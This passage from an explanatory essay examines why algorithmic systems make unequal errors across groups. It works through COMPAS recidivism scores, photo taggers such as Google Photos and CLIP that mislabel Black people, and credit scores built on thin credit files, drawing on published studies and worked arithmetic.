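The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates barely change, because the surplus recidivists had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's reply, which used the same faulty file. The gap in positive predictive value grows from about 4 points to 6, and slightly more than half of the white defendants who were flagged had no new arrest. The base rates remain about 12 points apart, so Chouldechova's explanation still applies.

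The mistake went unnoticed for three years in what Barenstein calls perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers often use such data to show off new methods without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

### What this implies about the cause

Some gap in error rates was unavoidable as long as Black and white defendants had different recorded rearrest rates, the score was imperfect, and flagged defendants in both groups were equally likely to be rearrested. Under those conditions, more training data and proper use of the scores would not have removed the gap, so neither under-representation nor misuse is needed to explain why there was one. Misuse is an unlikely explanation anyway, because ProPublica calculated its error rates by comparing scores with later arrests. Judges'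 decisions could affect those rates only through detention, which affects who gets arrested later.

There is also some direct evidence that COMPAS did not have less information about Black defendants. If it did, it should be worse at predicting which of them will reoffend. ProPublica tested this by taking pairs of defendants and checking whether the one who reoffended had the higher score. COMPAS ranked 62.3 per cent of pairs correctly for Black defendants and 62.5 per cent for white defendants, so it performed almost equally for both groups, though not very well for either.

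Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same with their own model, which they fitted to the Broward data to predict arrests for violent offences. It ranked defendants by risk slightly more accurately among Black defendants than among white ones (76 against 75 per cent), yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the model less accurate for Black defendants by merging people at high and low risk and giving them all the average score. This lowered the false positive rate, but it matched the white rate only when the model ranked Black defendants correctly just 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So a high false positive rate is not a reliable sign that a model lacks information about a group, and discarding information can lower the rate.

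Different base rates can make some gap in error rates unavoidable, but the choice of inputs can also widen it. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, used Broward County cases from 2013 to 2016 to study the effect of adding data on a defendant's neighbourhood to a risk score. The data improved predictions only negligibly but substantially widened the racial gap in false positive rates. Leaving out such data could therefore narrow the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

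The bigger difficulty is that the arithmetic takes the base rates as given. It shows that a difference in recorded arrests leads to a difference in errors, but not why 43 per cent of Black defendants and 30 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. It cannot distinguish a structural difference from label bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves attribute differences in recidivism to past social and economic discrimination, and they accept that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. Attributing the error gap to base rates rules out a few other explanations, but leaves the difference in base rates mostly unexplained.

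### Whether unequal error rates show discrimination

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. In their view, fairness means holding everyone to the same standard, so one should look at borderline cases to see whether the court detains Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white ones. An error rate doesn't show this, because it averages over many people who are nowhere near the borderline and depends heavily on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

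Suppose the police in Broward had arrested another 1,640 Black people for trivial offences, and that all of them had low scores and no later arrest. The 805 wrong flags would then be spread over 3,435 people instead of 1,795, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would drop to 23 per cent, the same as for white defendants. ProPublica's main disparity would disappear only because the police had arrested more Black people.

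Forcing the rates to be equal also does harm. Suppose that a court should detain anyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of violent reoffending. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to detain white defendants whose risk is at least 17 per cent, but Black defendants only if their risk is at least 31 per cent. (The paper swaps these two figures by mistake, as its next sentences show.) The court would detain white defendants whom it should release. It would also release some dangerous Black defendants, whose victims would often be Black.

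Northpointe's preferred measure, calibration, has similar problems. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and therefore scores people only by where they live. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank rejects every reliable Black applicant who lives in a risky area.

Chouldechova argues that error rates still matter because, if a flag brings a harsher penalty, the gap in false positive rates determines how much more one group is punished needlessly. If a flag means 30 extra days in jail, then among defendants who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants spend an average of 30 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 6.5, more days in jail than white defendants. The gap persists among people charged only with misdemeanours who have similar numbers of previous arrests, so serious criminal records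 do not explain it.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that error rates affect how much a person gains by behaving well. This seems to matter little for COMPAS, because good behaviour made about the same difference for both groups. Black defendants with a new arrest were 27 percentage points more likely to be flagged than those without a new arrest, and for white defendants the difference was 29 points.

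Error rates are thus weak evidence that something is wrong with the score, though they are good evidence of who is harmed by its mistakes. ProPublica's table shows that Black defendants were harmed more, but not that COMPAS rated them more harshly than white defendants who posed the same risk.

### What COMPAS seems to compute

ProPublica's reporters also fitted a statistical model to the scores. They found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, previous crimes and later arrests. If this is right, differences in base rates do not fully explain the different errors.

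Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, think the adjustment for age was too crude. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so they tried to reconstruct part of it. They looked for the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. According to Northpointe's documents, the score falls by the same amount with every year of age, so these lowest scores should form a straight line. Instead, they form a curve that is much steeper for young people. On the violence score, an extra year lowers the raw score by 0.205 for people under about 22 and by 0.026 for people over 48.

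ProPublica sorted people into only three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. A model that treats 27 and 33 as the same age will tend to attribute some of the effect of youth to race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores, knowing a defendant's race hardly helped predict the remainder. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

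They also tried a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The paper's abstract calls this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, but that is an exaggeration because COMPAS's gaps are about twice as large. According to earlier work they cite, though, a rule that uses age and the number of previous offences does have gaps as large as COMPAS's.

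The reconstruction is far from complete, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and schooling and none of the 10 on drug use. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores. Something else must account for the rest, possibly questions closely tied to poverty, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Their evidence undermines ProPublica's figure of 45 per cent, but it cannot show that the unseen part of the formula is harmless.

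Rudin and colleagues also found that some people had very low violence scores despite long and violent records. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, scored 1 out of 10. As they understand the formula, nothing in it could lower the score for such a record to 1, so they suspect that somebody entered the data wrongly or left some out. They cannot prove this without access to the formula.

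They blame the length of the questionnaire, because with over 100 answers per person, even a 1 per cent error rate would put a mistake on most forms. This probably overstates the danger. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, the company says that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The list of suspicious cases also does not show that such errors affect one race more than another, so they do not explain the racial gap. They can still have serious consequences for an individual. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry only afterwards, and because the formula was secret, he could not show that the error had changed his score.

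## Why photo taggers mistook people for animals

COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, so a lack of information about Black defendants is a poor explanation for its unequal errors. But the standard explanation for why Google Photos labeled two Black people as gorillas is that its software was trained on too few photos of Black people. This is plausible, and tests of similar systems partly support it. However, photo taggers have also mistaken white people for animals, and a shortage of Black faces in the training data does not easily explain why one tagger labeled a thermometer as a gun when the hand holding it was dark-skinned.

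### Two explanations from inside Google

Metz reports in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021) that the "gorillas" album Jacky Alciné found in June 2015 held more than 80 photos, all from a concert in a Brooklyn park nearly a year earlier. About two hours after Alciné complained on Twitter, Yonatan Zunger of Google asked him for permission to examine his account data, according to CBS News. Google's first fix failed, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, and the company then dropped the label. WNYC reports that all this took no more than 14 hours.

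Zunger said at the time that obscured faces can cause such problems, as can the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting" (The Guardian, *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app*, 2015). He added that the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs for similar reasons. In another tweet, reproduced by the news site Colorlines, he said that until recently it had confused white faces with dogs and seals.

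The standard explanation is that the training photos included too few Black people. Two former employees gave this explanation to The New York Times eight years later, and said that too few employees had tried the feature before its release.

The former employees blamed the training data, while Zunger mostly blamed the input photos. Alciné's tweet that "it's only photos I have with her it's doing this with", quoted in the same AI Incident Database story, favours Zunger's explanation. Alciné is Black too, so if he had other photos of himself in his account, something besides skin colour must have mattered. All 80 photos came from one concert, so a single combination of light and angle could account for the whole album.

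The former employees, however, had worked on the system, whereas Zunger ran Google's social products and spoke within days, in general terms. Google later said it had diversified its image datasets, which suggests it saw a weakness there. Zunger himself listed "better recognition of dark-skinned faces" among the planned improvements. A shortage of training photos is an obvious possible cause of poor recognition, but so is a badly exposed photo.

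*Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an article by Kayser-Bril for the research group AlgorithmWatch, lists other possible causes for image taggers in general. The people who labelled the training pictures may have used racist tropes, which would be label bias, or the engineers may not have made fairness a goal of the training. Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

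No such audit has established the cause of Google Photos' error. Google could have retrained the 2015 model with more pictures of Black people and tried Alciné's photos again, but users could not have seen the result because the company had blocked the label. We can conclude only that the software was worse at recognising dark-skinned faces than it should have been, and that two people who knew it well thought the training data were the reason. We do not know how much of the error came from the data and how much from the concert photos.

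### How a shortage of pictures leads to errors

The two explanations could fit together. Suppose, for example, that a company trains a tagger on 9,400 pictures of light-skinned people, 100 of dark-skinned people and 500 of gorillas.

The program lowers the average penalty in small steps, adjusting the model's weights after each batch of pictures. A batch of 100 contains, on average, 94 pictures of light-skinned people, five of gorillas and one of a dark-skinned person. Almost every adjustment therefore favours features that work on light-skinned faces. For example, the model will come to rely on the contrast between eyebrows and skin if it is a good sign of a human face in the 94 pictures, even if it is a poor one in the picture of the dark-skinned person.

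The 100 pictures also give only a rough idea of how much dark-skinned people differ from one another. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an estimate from 100 pictures is nearly ten times as uncertain as one from 9,400.

This explains why the model makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people, but not why it would label them "gorilla". If a photo is so dim that the model can detect only a dark face, a model that minimises average error will assign that label, because 500 of the 600 training pictures with a dark face show gorillas and the label is therefore right 83 per cent of the time. Even if every picture of a dark-skinned person were this dim, this would cause only 100 mistakes in 10,000 pictures.

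Now suppose that the company had collected 2,000 pictures of dark-skinned people and 7,500 of light-skinned people. Gorillas would make up only 500 of the 2,500 dark faces, or 20 per cent, so the best guess for the same dim photo would be "person". The model's output would change because the odds in its training data had changed, even though the photo was no clearer.

In this example, bad lighting determines how often the model has to guess, and the training data determine what it guesses. If Google Photos worked in a similar way, Zunger and the former employees could both have been right. The guess depends on the number of pictures of dark-skinned people relative to the number of pictures of gorillas. Deleting 450 of the gorilla pictures would therefore also make "person" the better guess, although it would add no information about dark-skinned people.

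A shortage of Black people in the training photos is unlikely to explain why white faces were confused with dogs and seals, since those photos presumably included plenty of white people. Zunger's tweets are therefore evidence that a tagger can mistake people for animals even when their group is well represented. But the tweets contain no figures, so they don't show that the mistake was equally common for all races.

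### Gender Shades and later accuracy tests

The best-known measurements of unequal accuracy come from tests of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that a face-detection program could not find her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and others, and compared error rates for each combination of skin tone and sex.

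Metz reports that the services got the sex of light-skinned men wrong in about 1 per cent of photos. For dark-skinned women, Microsoft's service was wrong in about 21 per cent and IBM's in about 35 per cent. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later found that Amazon's service made no mistakes with light-skinned men but took dark-skinned women for men 31 per cent of the time. Amazon objected that these tests did not match how it had designed the service to be used.

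After *Gender Shades* appeared, the companies it named updated their systems and greatly reduced the gaps, especially for dark-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). So most of the original gap was avoidable. We can't tell from the improvement alone whether the companies added training photos or changed something else.

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to testing the cause. It measured how well common face datasets cover each combination of age, race and sex, trained classifiers on such data, and concluded that imbalance in the data was a main cause of the unequal results. It also narrowed the gaps by combining three techniques, but only one of them, giving some training examples more weight than others, acts directly on the imbalance. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence about the cause.

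Some software still has these gaps. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on faces generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion. InsightFace and DeepFace did worst on Black women. On faces from the older version, InsightFace got their sex right 39.5 per cent of the time and DeepFace 32.5 per cent. On faces from the newer version, both were right 58.5 per cent of the time. FairFace was right at least 95.5 per cent of the time for women of every race.

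FairFace is also the name of a face dataset that researchers designed to balance race, sex and age, so we would expect this result if balanced data help. But the three classifiers may differ in other ways that affect the result, and generated faces may be unlike real ones.

Random guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so a lack of information alone can't explain why a classifier is right only a third of the time. Something about these faces pushes it towards "man". Facial expression has a similar effect. Across all races, InsightFace classified 84.8 per cent of "happy" female faces from the older generator as female, but only 28.5 per cent of the "unhappy" ones. It seems to have learned to associate cheerfulness with women.

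### All mistakes cost the same

Even a model with ample data makes some mistakes, and ordinary training does not favour harmless mistakes over harmful ones. The usual penalty for a training picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If the model gives "person" a probability of 10 per cent for a picture of a person, the penalty is 2.3, whether the other 90 per cent goes to "statue" or to "gorilla".

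Engineers can correct for this when they decide which labels to display. Suppose that calling a person a gorilla is c times as bad as failing to label a real gorilla, and that the model gives "gorilla" a probability of p. If the probability is accurate, showing the label has an average cost of c(1 − p), and withholding it has an average cost of p. The app should therefore show the label only if

p > c/(1 + c).

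The cut-off is 50 per cent when the two mistakes are equally bad (c = 1) and 99.9 per cent when the insult is 999 times as bad as the other mistake (c = 999). Google's complete ban on the label is right only if c is infinite or the model's probabilities are too unreliable to use.

In the invented example, the model gave the dim photos an 83 per cent probability of showing gorillas, so any c above 5 would have prevented the insulting label. It would also have left equally dim photos of real gorillas unlabelled. When a model is wrongly certain, preventing the error takes a far higher cut-off, and raising it enough would leave almost no gorillas labelled.

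Somebody also has to decide which mistakes are serious. A tagger that gives each picture one of 1,000 labels can confuse them in 999,000 ways, and most of these are merely silly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that people would have to use thousands or millions of examples to explain to the machine why specific mistakes are wrong. Some of those mistakes would be hard to anticipate. The Guardian reports that a month before the Google incident, the photo site Flickr was criticised because its tagger had labelled Black people "ape" and "animal". It had also labelled pictures of concentration camps "jungle gym".

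### The list of labels

A tagger that chooses from a fixed list of labels can only insult people with labels on that list. Some lists contain plain abuse. *Excavating AI*, an essay about ImageNet, one of the most widely used collections of training pictures, reports that ImageNet labels a woman in a bikini "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop" and a child in sunglasses "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Whoever compiles the list can delete such labels without losing anything useful. "Gorilla" is a harder case because it is accurate for gorillas and insulting only when the app applies it to a person.

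A list of labels can also do harm by omitting one. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) discusses an earlier study in which commercial gender classifiers did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. If the only options are "male" and "female", more training photos cannot give a non-binary person a correct label.

Customers often cannot check which tags a photo tagger can assign, because many providers do not disclose the full set, as Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues note in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (2019). They ran 597 portraits through six commercial taggers. The people in the portraits all wore the same grey T-shirt and posed in the same neutral way, yet the taggers added words such as "attractive", "pensive" and "athlete". The error rate of such a tagger is hard to determine because there is no agreed list of correct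 words for a stranger's face.

### OpenAI's face test

CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, shows how much the list of labels matters. It learned from captioned images on the web to score how well text fits a picture. A developer can therefore give it any list of labels, and it will pick the one that fits best, even if every label is wrong.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a test in which CLIP labeled 10,000 faces from the FairFace dataset. It chose from 14 ordinary labels, one for men and one for women of each of seven racial groups, and seven labels that the researchers added: four non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which CLIP had to identify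 the person's sex.

| Group | Non-human label | Crime-related label | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 96.7% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 98.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 95.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 97.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 98.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 96.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 96.6% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label more than twice as often as white faces, yet it identified the sex of Black people slightly more accurately than that of white people. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the simplest under-representation explanation, that CLIP had seen too few Black faces to learn them properly.

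The crime-related labels are more surprising, because white faces received them most often. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that every ordinary label on the list named a race. People who write captions may seldom mention that someone is white, so CLIP may match a white man's photo only weakly to "white man" and choose "suspicious person" instead. In another test in the same paper, CLIP correctly identified only 58 per cent of white people as white, but 91 per cent of everyone else as non-white.

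People under 20 had received the insulting labels more often than older adults, so the researchers added "child" to the list of labels and ran the test again. The share given a non-human or crime-related label fell from 35.0 to 4.3 per cent among children aged 3 to 9, and from 29.5 to 14.7 per cent among those aged 10 to 19. It hardly changed among people in their thirties.

The model was the same. CLIP scores each label separately, so an extra label cannot change how the others rank and can only replace them on some pictures. About 31 per cent of the younger children must therefore have moved directly from an insulting label to "child". The original list had no good description of a small child, so CLIP had assigned the closest label available. By the intervention test, the list was a cause of most of the insulting labels given to young children.

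We learn less about race from this experiment, because the researchers published the effect of the new label by age only. We don't know how far it narrowed the gap between Black and white faces. A third of the labels on offer were also insults, so the 14.4 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a photo app would insult Black users.

Raising the cut-off also hides some of CLIP's associations without removing them from the model. The researchers had CLIP label portraits of members of the US Congress with occupations. When they showed only labels with a probability of at least 4 per cent, the top results for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a cut-off of 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

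### Whether larger datasets help

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger datasets solve the problem, as they should if it were only a shortage of pictures. The study compared 14 models similar to CLIP, each trained on one of two public collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M (400 million samples) or LAION-2B (2 billion). Models trained on the larger collection were less likely to label a portrait "chimpanzee", "gorilla" or "orangutan", but more likely to label it "criminal".

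With more data, the probability of the "criminal" label rose in the larger models, by 65 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for Latino men, but fell in the smaller ones, by 20 and 47 per cent respectively. So the amount of data does not determine the result by itself, and a study of only one model size would have missed this difference.

An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reports that "criminal" was the top label for 21.2 per cent of Black women's faces with the model trained on the smaller collection and 41.3 per cent with the model trained on the larger one. These figures depend heavily on the list of labels, which offered "human being" alongside several insulting alternatives. Hardly anyone captions a portrait "human being", and the two models chose it for only 19 and 9 per cent of all faces. The percentages themselves probably reflect the list more than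 the models, but the rise is still informative because both models were given the same list.

The ape labels seem to become rare in better models. *DataComp* (2023) repeated OpenAI's test with newer models and found that non-human labels made up at most 0.1 per cent of the results in any group, though crime-related labels remained common. Some of these models were trained on pictures with blurred faces, so a tagger does not need clear pictures of Black faces to avoid calling Black people apes. This is evidence against the view that missing faces are the only possible cause.

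This difference makes sense if the two kinds of mistake have different sources. More pictures help a model tell people from apes because the captions nearly always label them correctly. If captions link some groups with crime, more of them will strengthen that link in the model. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found something similar for first impressions of faces in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, where models trained on larger datasets had biases closer to people's.

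### Learned associations

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured these links directly. They used software to find nearly 200 million people in the collection and classify their apparent sex and race. There were about four times as many white people as Black people, the next largest group. They then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. In these pictures, the share of Black people was 51 per cent higher than in the whole collection, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206 per cent higher, and the share of white people was 22 per cent lower.

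The classification by race is rough, because the race of more than half of the people was unclear, and even two human annotators often disagreed. Still, Black people were under-represented in the collection and over-represented in its pictures about crime. Doubling the collection from the same sources would not change either proportion.

The counts also make the shortage a less likely explanation for OpenAI's results. East Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people each appeared less often than Black people in LAION-400M, yet CLIP labelled their faces as non-human less often. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI trained CLIP on a different dataset.

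Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such links carry over into models, and found that the gender links do. How often a word appeared with pictures of women rather than men predicted about 60 to 70 per cent of the word-to-word variation in the models' gender bias. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

According to Metz, the New York company Clarifai trained a pornography filter on pictures from pornographic websites and harmless pictures from stock-photo agencies. The people in the stock photos were mostly white and those in the pornography were not, so the filter learned to treat Black people as a sign of pornography. Adding more pictures of Black people to the stock photos would have helped, but adding them to the pornography would have made the filter worse.

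A model can also associate a label with something other than a person's appearance. In an example from *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), drawing a circle round someone in an ordinary photo made CLIP more likely to label them "missing person" or "suspected murderer". The researchers suspect, but could not confirm, that the training data included police footage and missing-person notices with similar marks. The face was the same with and without the circle, so unfamiliarity with the face cannot explain the change.

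AlgorithmWatch tried something similar with skin colour in April 2020, when the coronavirus had suddenly made hand-held thermometers common. Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person with a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. Because the two pictures differed in other ways, the testers also tried a picture of a dark hand holding a thermometer. The service labelled it "gun" too, but when they put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label changed to "monocular".

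Kayser-Bril suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data. The data also contained too few thermometers. A model that doesn't recognise an object has to rely on its surroundings, which is how other systems have mistaken dogs on snow for wolves. Here the surroundings included the colour of a hand. Nobody outside Google could inspect the training data, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

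Google apologised, but said the service had mislabelled objects as firearms across a range of skin tones and that it had found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who tried several pictures herself, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. AlgorithmWatch's findings are compatible with this. The overlay shows that the colour of the hand affected the label in one picture, although an artificial patch of colour may have affected the label in other ways too. It would take hundreds of pictures to show that the service mislabelled objects as guns more often in dark hands than in light ones.

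Google then raised the confidence the service required to display "gun", and the label disappeared from the test picture. Kayser-Bril reports that when AlgorithmWatch later tried cartoon characters, a dark overlay on the skin in most cases made the same service label them as animals.

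## Credit records that say less about some borrowers

More pictures of dark-skinned people can improve a photo tagger trained on too few of them. Lenders, however, may have too little information about an individual borrower. A credit bureau may hold records on millions of people but have only one credit card and eight months of payments on file for the person who wants a loan. Adding other people's records to the training data does little to make up for such a thin file.

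### From a credit file to a score

American lenders report their customers' balances and payments to three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A formula turns each customer's file into a score, usually from 300 to 850, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. Albanesi and Vamossy report in *Credit Scores* (2024) that FICO attributes 35 per cent of the variation in its scores to payment history, 30 per cent to amounts owed, 15 per cent to the length of the credit history, and 10 per cent each to new credit and the mix of loan types. The formula is not allowed to include race, sex, income or address.

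Some credit files contain too little information to produce a score. Toh (2026) reports in *Building Credit with Rent Data* that FICO requires an account at least six months old and some activity in the past six months, while VantageScore requires only one month of history. But most adults meet these conditions. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked the credit records of over 25 million Americans to census and tax data and found that 93 per cent of Black and 96 per cent of white 35-year-olds had a score in 2020.

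The more common problem is a score based on little credit history. Someone who has had one credit card for a year and never missed a payment may be careful, or may not have lost a job yet. Fifteen years of payments on a mortgage and several cards are better evidence. Albanesi and Vamossy count a credit file as thin if it covers less than ten years or fewer than three types of loan. By this broad definition, 64 per cent of borrowers in mostly Black and Hispanic areas have thin files, compared with 47 per cent elsewhere. The share is 93 per cent among the poorest fifth of borrowers and 39 per cent among everyone else.

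### Why noise costs good borrowers loans

Imagine applicants whose reliability, in points, averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Each file gives a reading of its owner's reliability that is right on average but contains a random error with standard deviation e. The lender's best estimate lies between the reading and the average applicant:

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × 50, where w = 10²/(10² + e²).

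The larger the error, the smaller the weight w. A lender who requires an estimate of at least 56 would treat thick and thin files like this:

| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error, e | 5 | 10 |
| Weight on the reading, w | 80% | 50% |
| Estimate if the reading is 60 | 58 | 55 |
| Chance of a loan for someone whose reliability is really 60 | 69% | 42% |
| Share of all applicants who get a loan | 25% | 20% |

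Applicants with thin files are just as reliable on average, and their files don't err in any particular direction. The lender has no prejudice either. Yet a good borrower's chance of a loan falls from 69 to 42 per cent, because half of any above-average reading from a thin file is, on average, luck. (A more lenient lender would produce the opposite result for the group as a whole. With a requirement of 44 points, 75 per cent of applicants with thick files and 80 per cent of those with thin ones would get a loan, since noise also makes it harder to spot bad risks.)

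Real credit scores ignore race, so they pull a borrower with little credit history towards the average for everyone with a similar file. If a group repays less often than that average, its members as a whole look safer than they are, while its reliable members look riskier. Bakker and colleagues found both patterns. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black borrowers and 47 per cent of white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. But among people who did not fall behind, Black borrowers' scores were on average 71 points lower than white borrowers' scores.

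As with COMPAS, unequal base rates make some conflict of this kind unavoidable, so these figures do not show how much thin files contribute. The change in the score gap with age is a better clue. Horwich (2026) reports in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article about the same research, that 25-year-old Black consumers with spotless records before and afterwards score over 30 points lower than comparable white consumers. By middle age the gap has shrunk by more than half, which we would expect if scores became more accurate as files filled up.

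### Whether the records or the models are at fault

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the noise directly. They combined TransUnion's records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 with marketing data, property deeds and information about mortgage lenders. Credit files do not include race, so Blattner and Nelson inferred it from names and addresses, and put all racial and ethnic minorities in one group.

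VantageScore ranked a defaulter below someone who repaid in 86.3 per cent of pairs of non-minority mortgage applicants, but only 80.5 per cent of pairs of minority applicants. The gap between higher-income and low-income applicants was larger, at 86.8 against 78.7 per cent. ProPublica's similar check of COMPAS found no such gap, so a lack of information about one group is a more plausible explanation in lending than in the case of COMPAS.

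The test requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. As a substitute, Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Among approved borrowers, 42 per cent of those who fell that far behind on one of these debts also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. The substitute is therefore informative, but it misses about two thirds of the borrowers who fell behind on their mortgages.

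The noise could also have come from the formula. Minority applicants made up only 23 per cent of the sample that Blattner and Nelson used to train their own models, so a model might have fitted them poorly. They trained one model on everyone, then a separate model for each group, and then a joint model in which both groups had equal weight. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly by their most accurate type of model, and by VantageScore in the same sample:

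| | Non-minority | Minority | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 82.9% | 77.4% | 5.5 |
| One model for everyone | 88.7% | 84.0% | 4.7 |
| Separate models | 88.7% | 83.9% | 4.8 |
| Equal weight for both groups | 88.6% | 84.0% | 4.6 |

Neither separate models nor equal weights changed the gap much, so by the intervention test, the use of a single formula and under-representation were not important causes of it.

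Differences in the credit files explained more of the gap in accuracy. VantageScore ranked 72 per cent of pairs correctly among people with one or two accounts and 85 per cent among those with 10 to 14. It was also less accurate for people with a serious past default. Blattner and Nelson sorted the files into nine kinds by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Minority applicants more often had the less informative kinds, and this difference accounted for 46 per cent of the gap in accuracy. For low-income applicants, it accounted for 53 per cent.

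Thin files with a serious default were more common among minority applicants (24 per cent) than among others (11 per cent). Thin files without any default were about equally common among minority applicants (14 per cent) and others (15 per cent), so thinness alone is not the main difference.

The rest of the gap arises mostly among people who have never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson tried adding records of payday loans, which the main bureaus often lack, but the gap did not shrink. They suspect that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes. If so, part of what they call noise is uncertainty about the future, which no record of past payments could remove. Their evidence that tailoring the model does not help is therefore stronger than their evidence that fuller records would help.

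Albanesi and Vamossy take a different view of how much a better model can do. They trained one on Experian files, using the kinds of information that ordinary credit scores use. In mostly Black and Hispanic areas, it ranked 88.1 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 80.2 per cent for a widely used credit score. Elsewhere the figures were 91.0 and 86.4 per cent, so the gap between the two groups of areas was 2.9 points with their model and 6.2 with the credit score. Their model did almost as well with thin files as with thick ones.

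The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Blattner and Nelson tested whether tailoring a model to minority borrowers helps those borrowers, while Albanesi and Vamossy tested whether a better model for everyone helps them. Blattner and Nelson's own model also narrowed the gap slightly compared with VantageScore. Albanesi and Vamossy found a larger improvement, perhaps because they studied borrowers in general rather than mortgage applicants and used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. Conventional formulas probably add some noise of their own, but a gap remained in both studies even with the best model.

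### What equally precise scores would change

The six-point gap in accuracy is not enough to estimate how many people fail to get a loan, so Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender much like the one in the example above. Applicants' true risk follows a bell curve, whose average and spread can differ between groups. The lender sees two noisy signals: the credit score, and everything else combined, such as the applicant's income and the value of the house. The lender weights each signal by its precision and approves everyone whose estimated risk is low enough.

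Nobody can observe the noise directly, so Blattner and Nelson searched for the values that made the model reproduce what they could observe, including approval rates, the scores of approved and refused applicants, and how closely defaults followed the scores.

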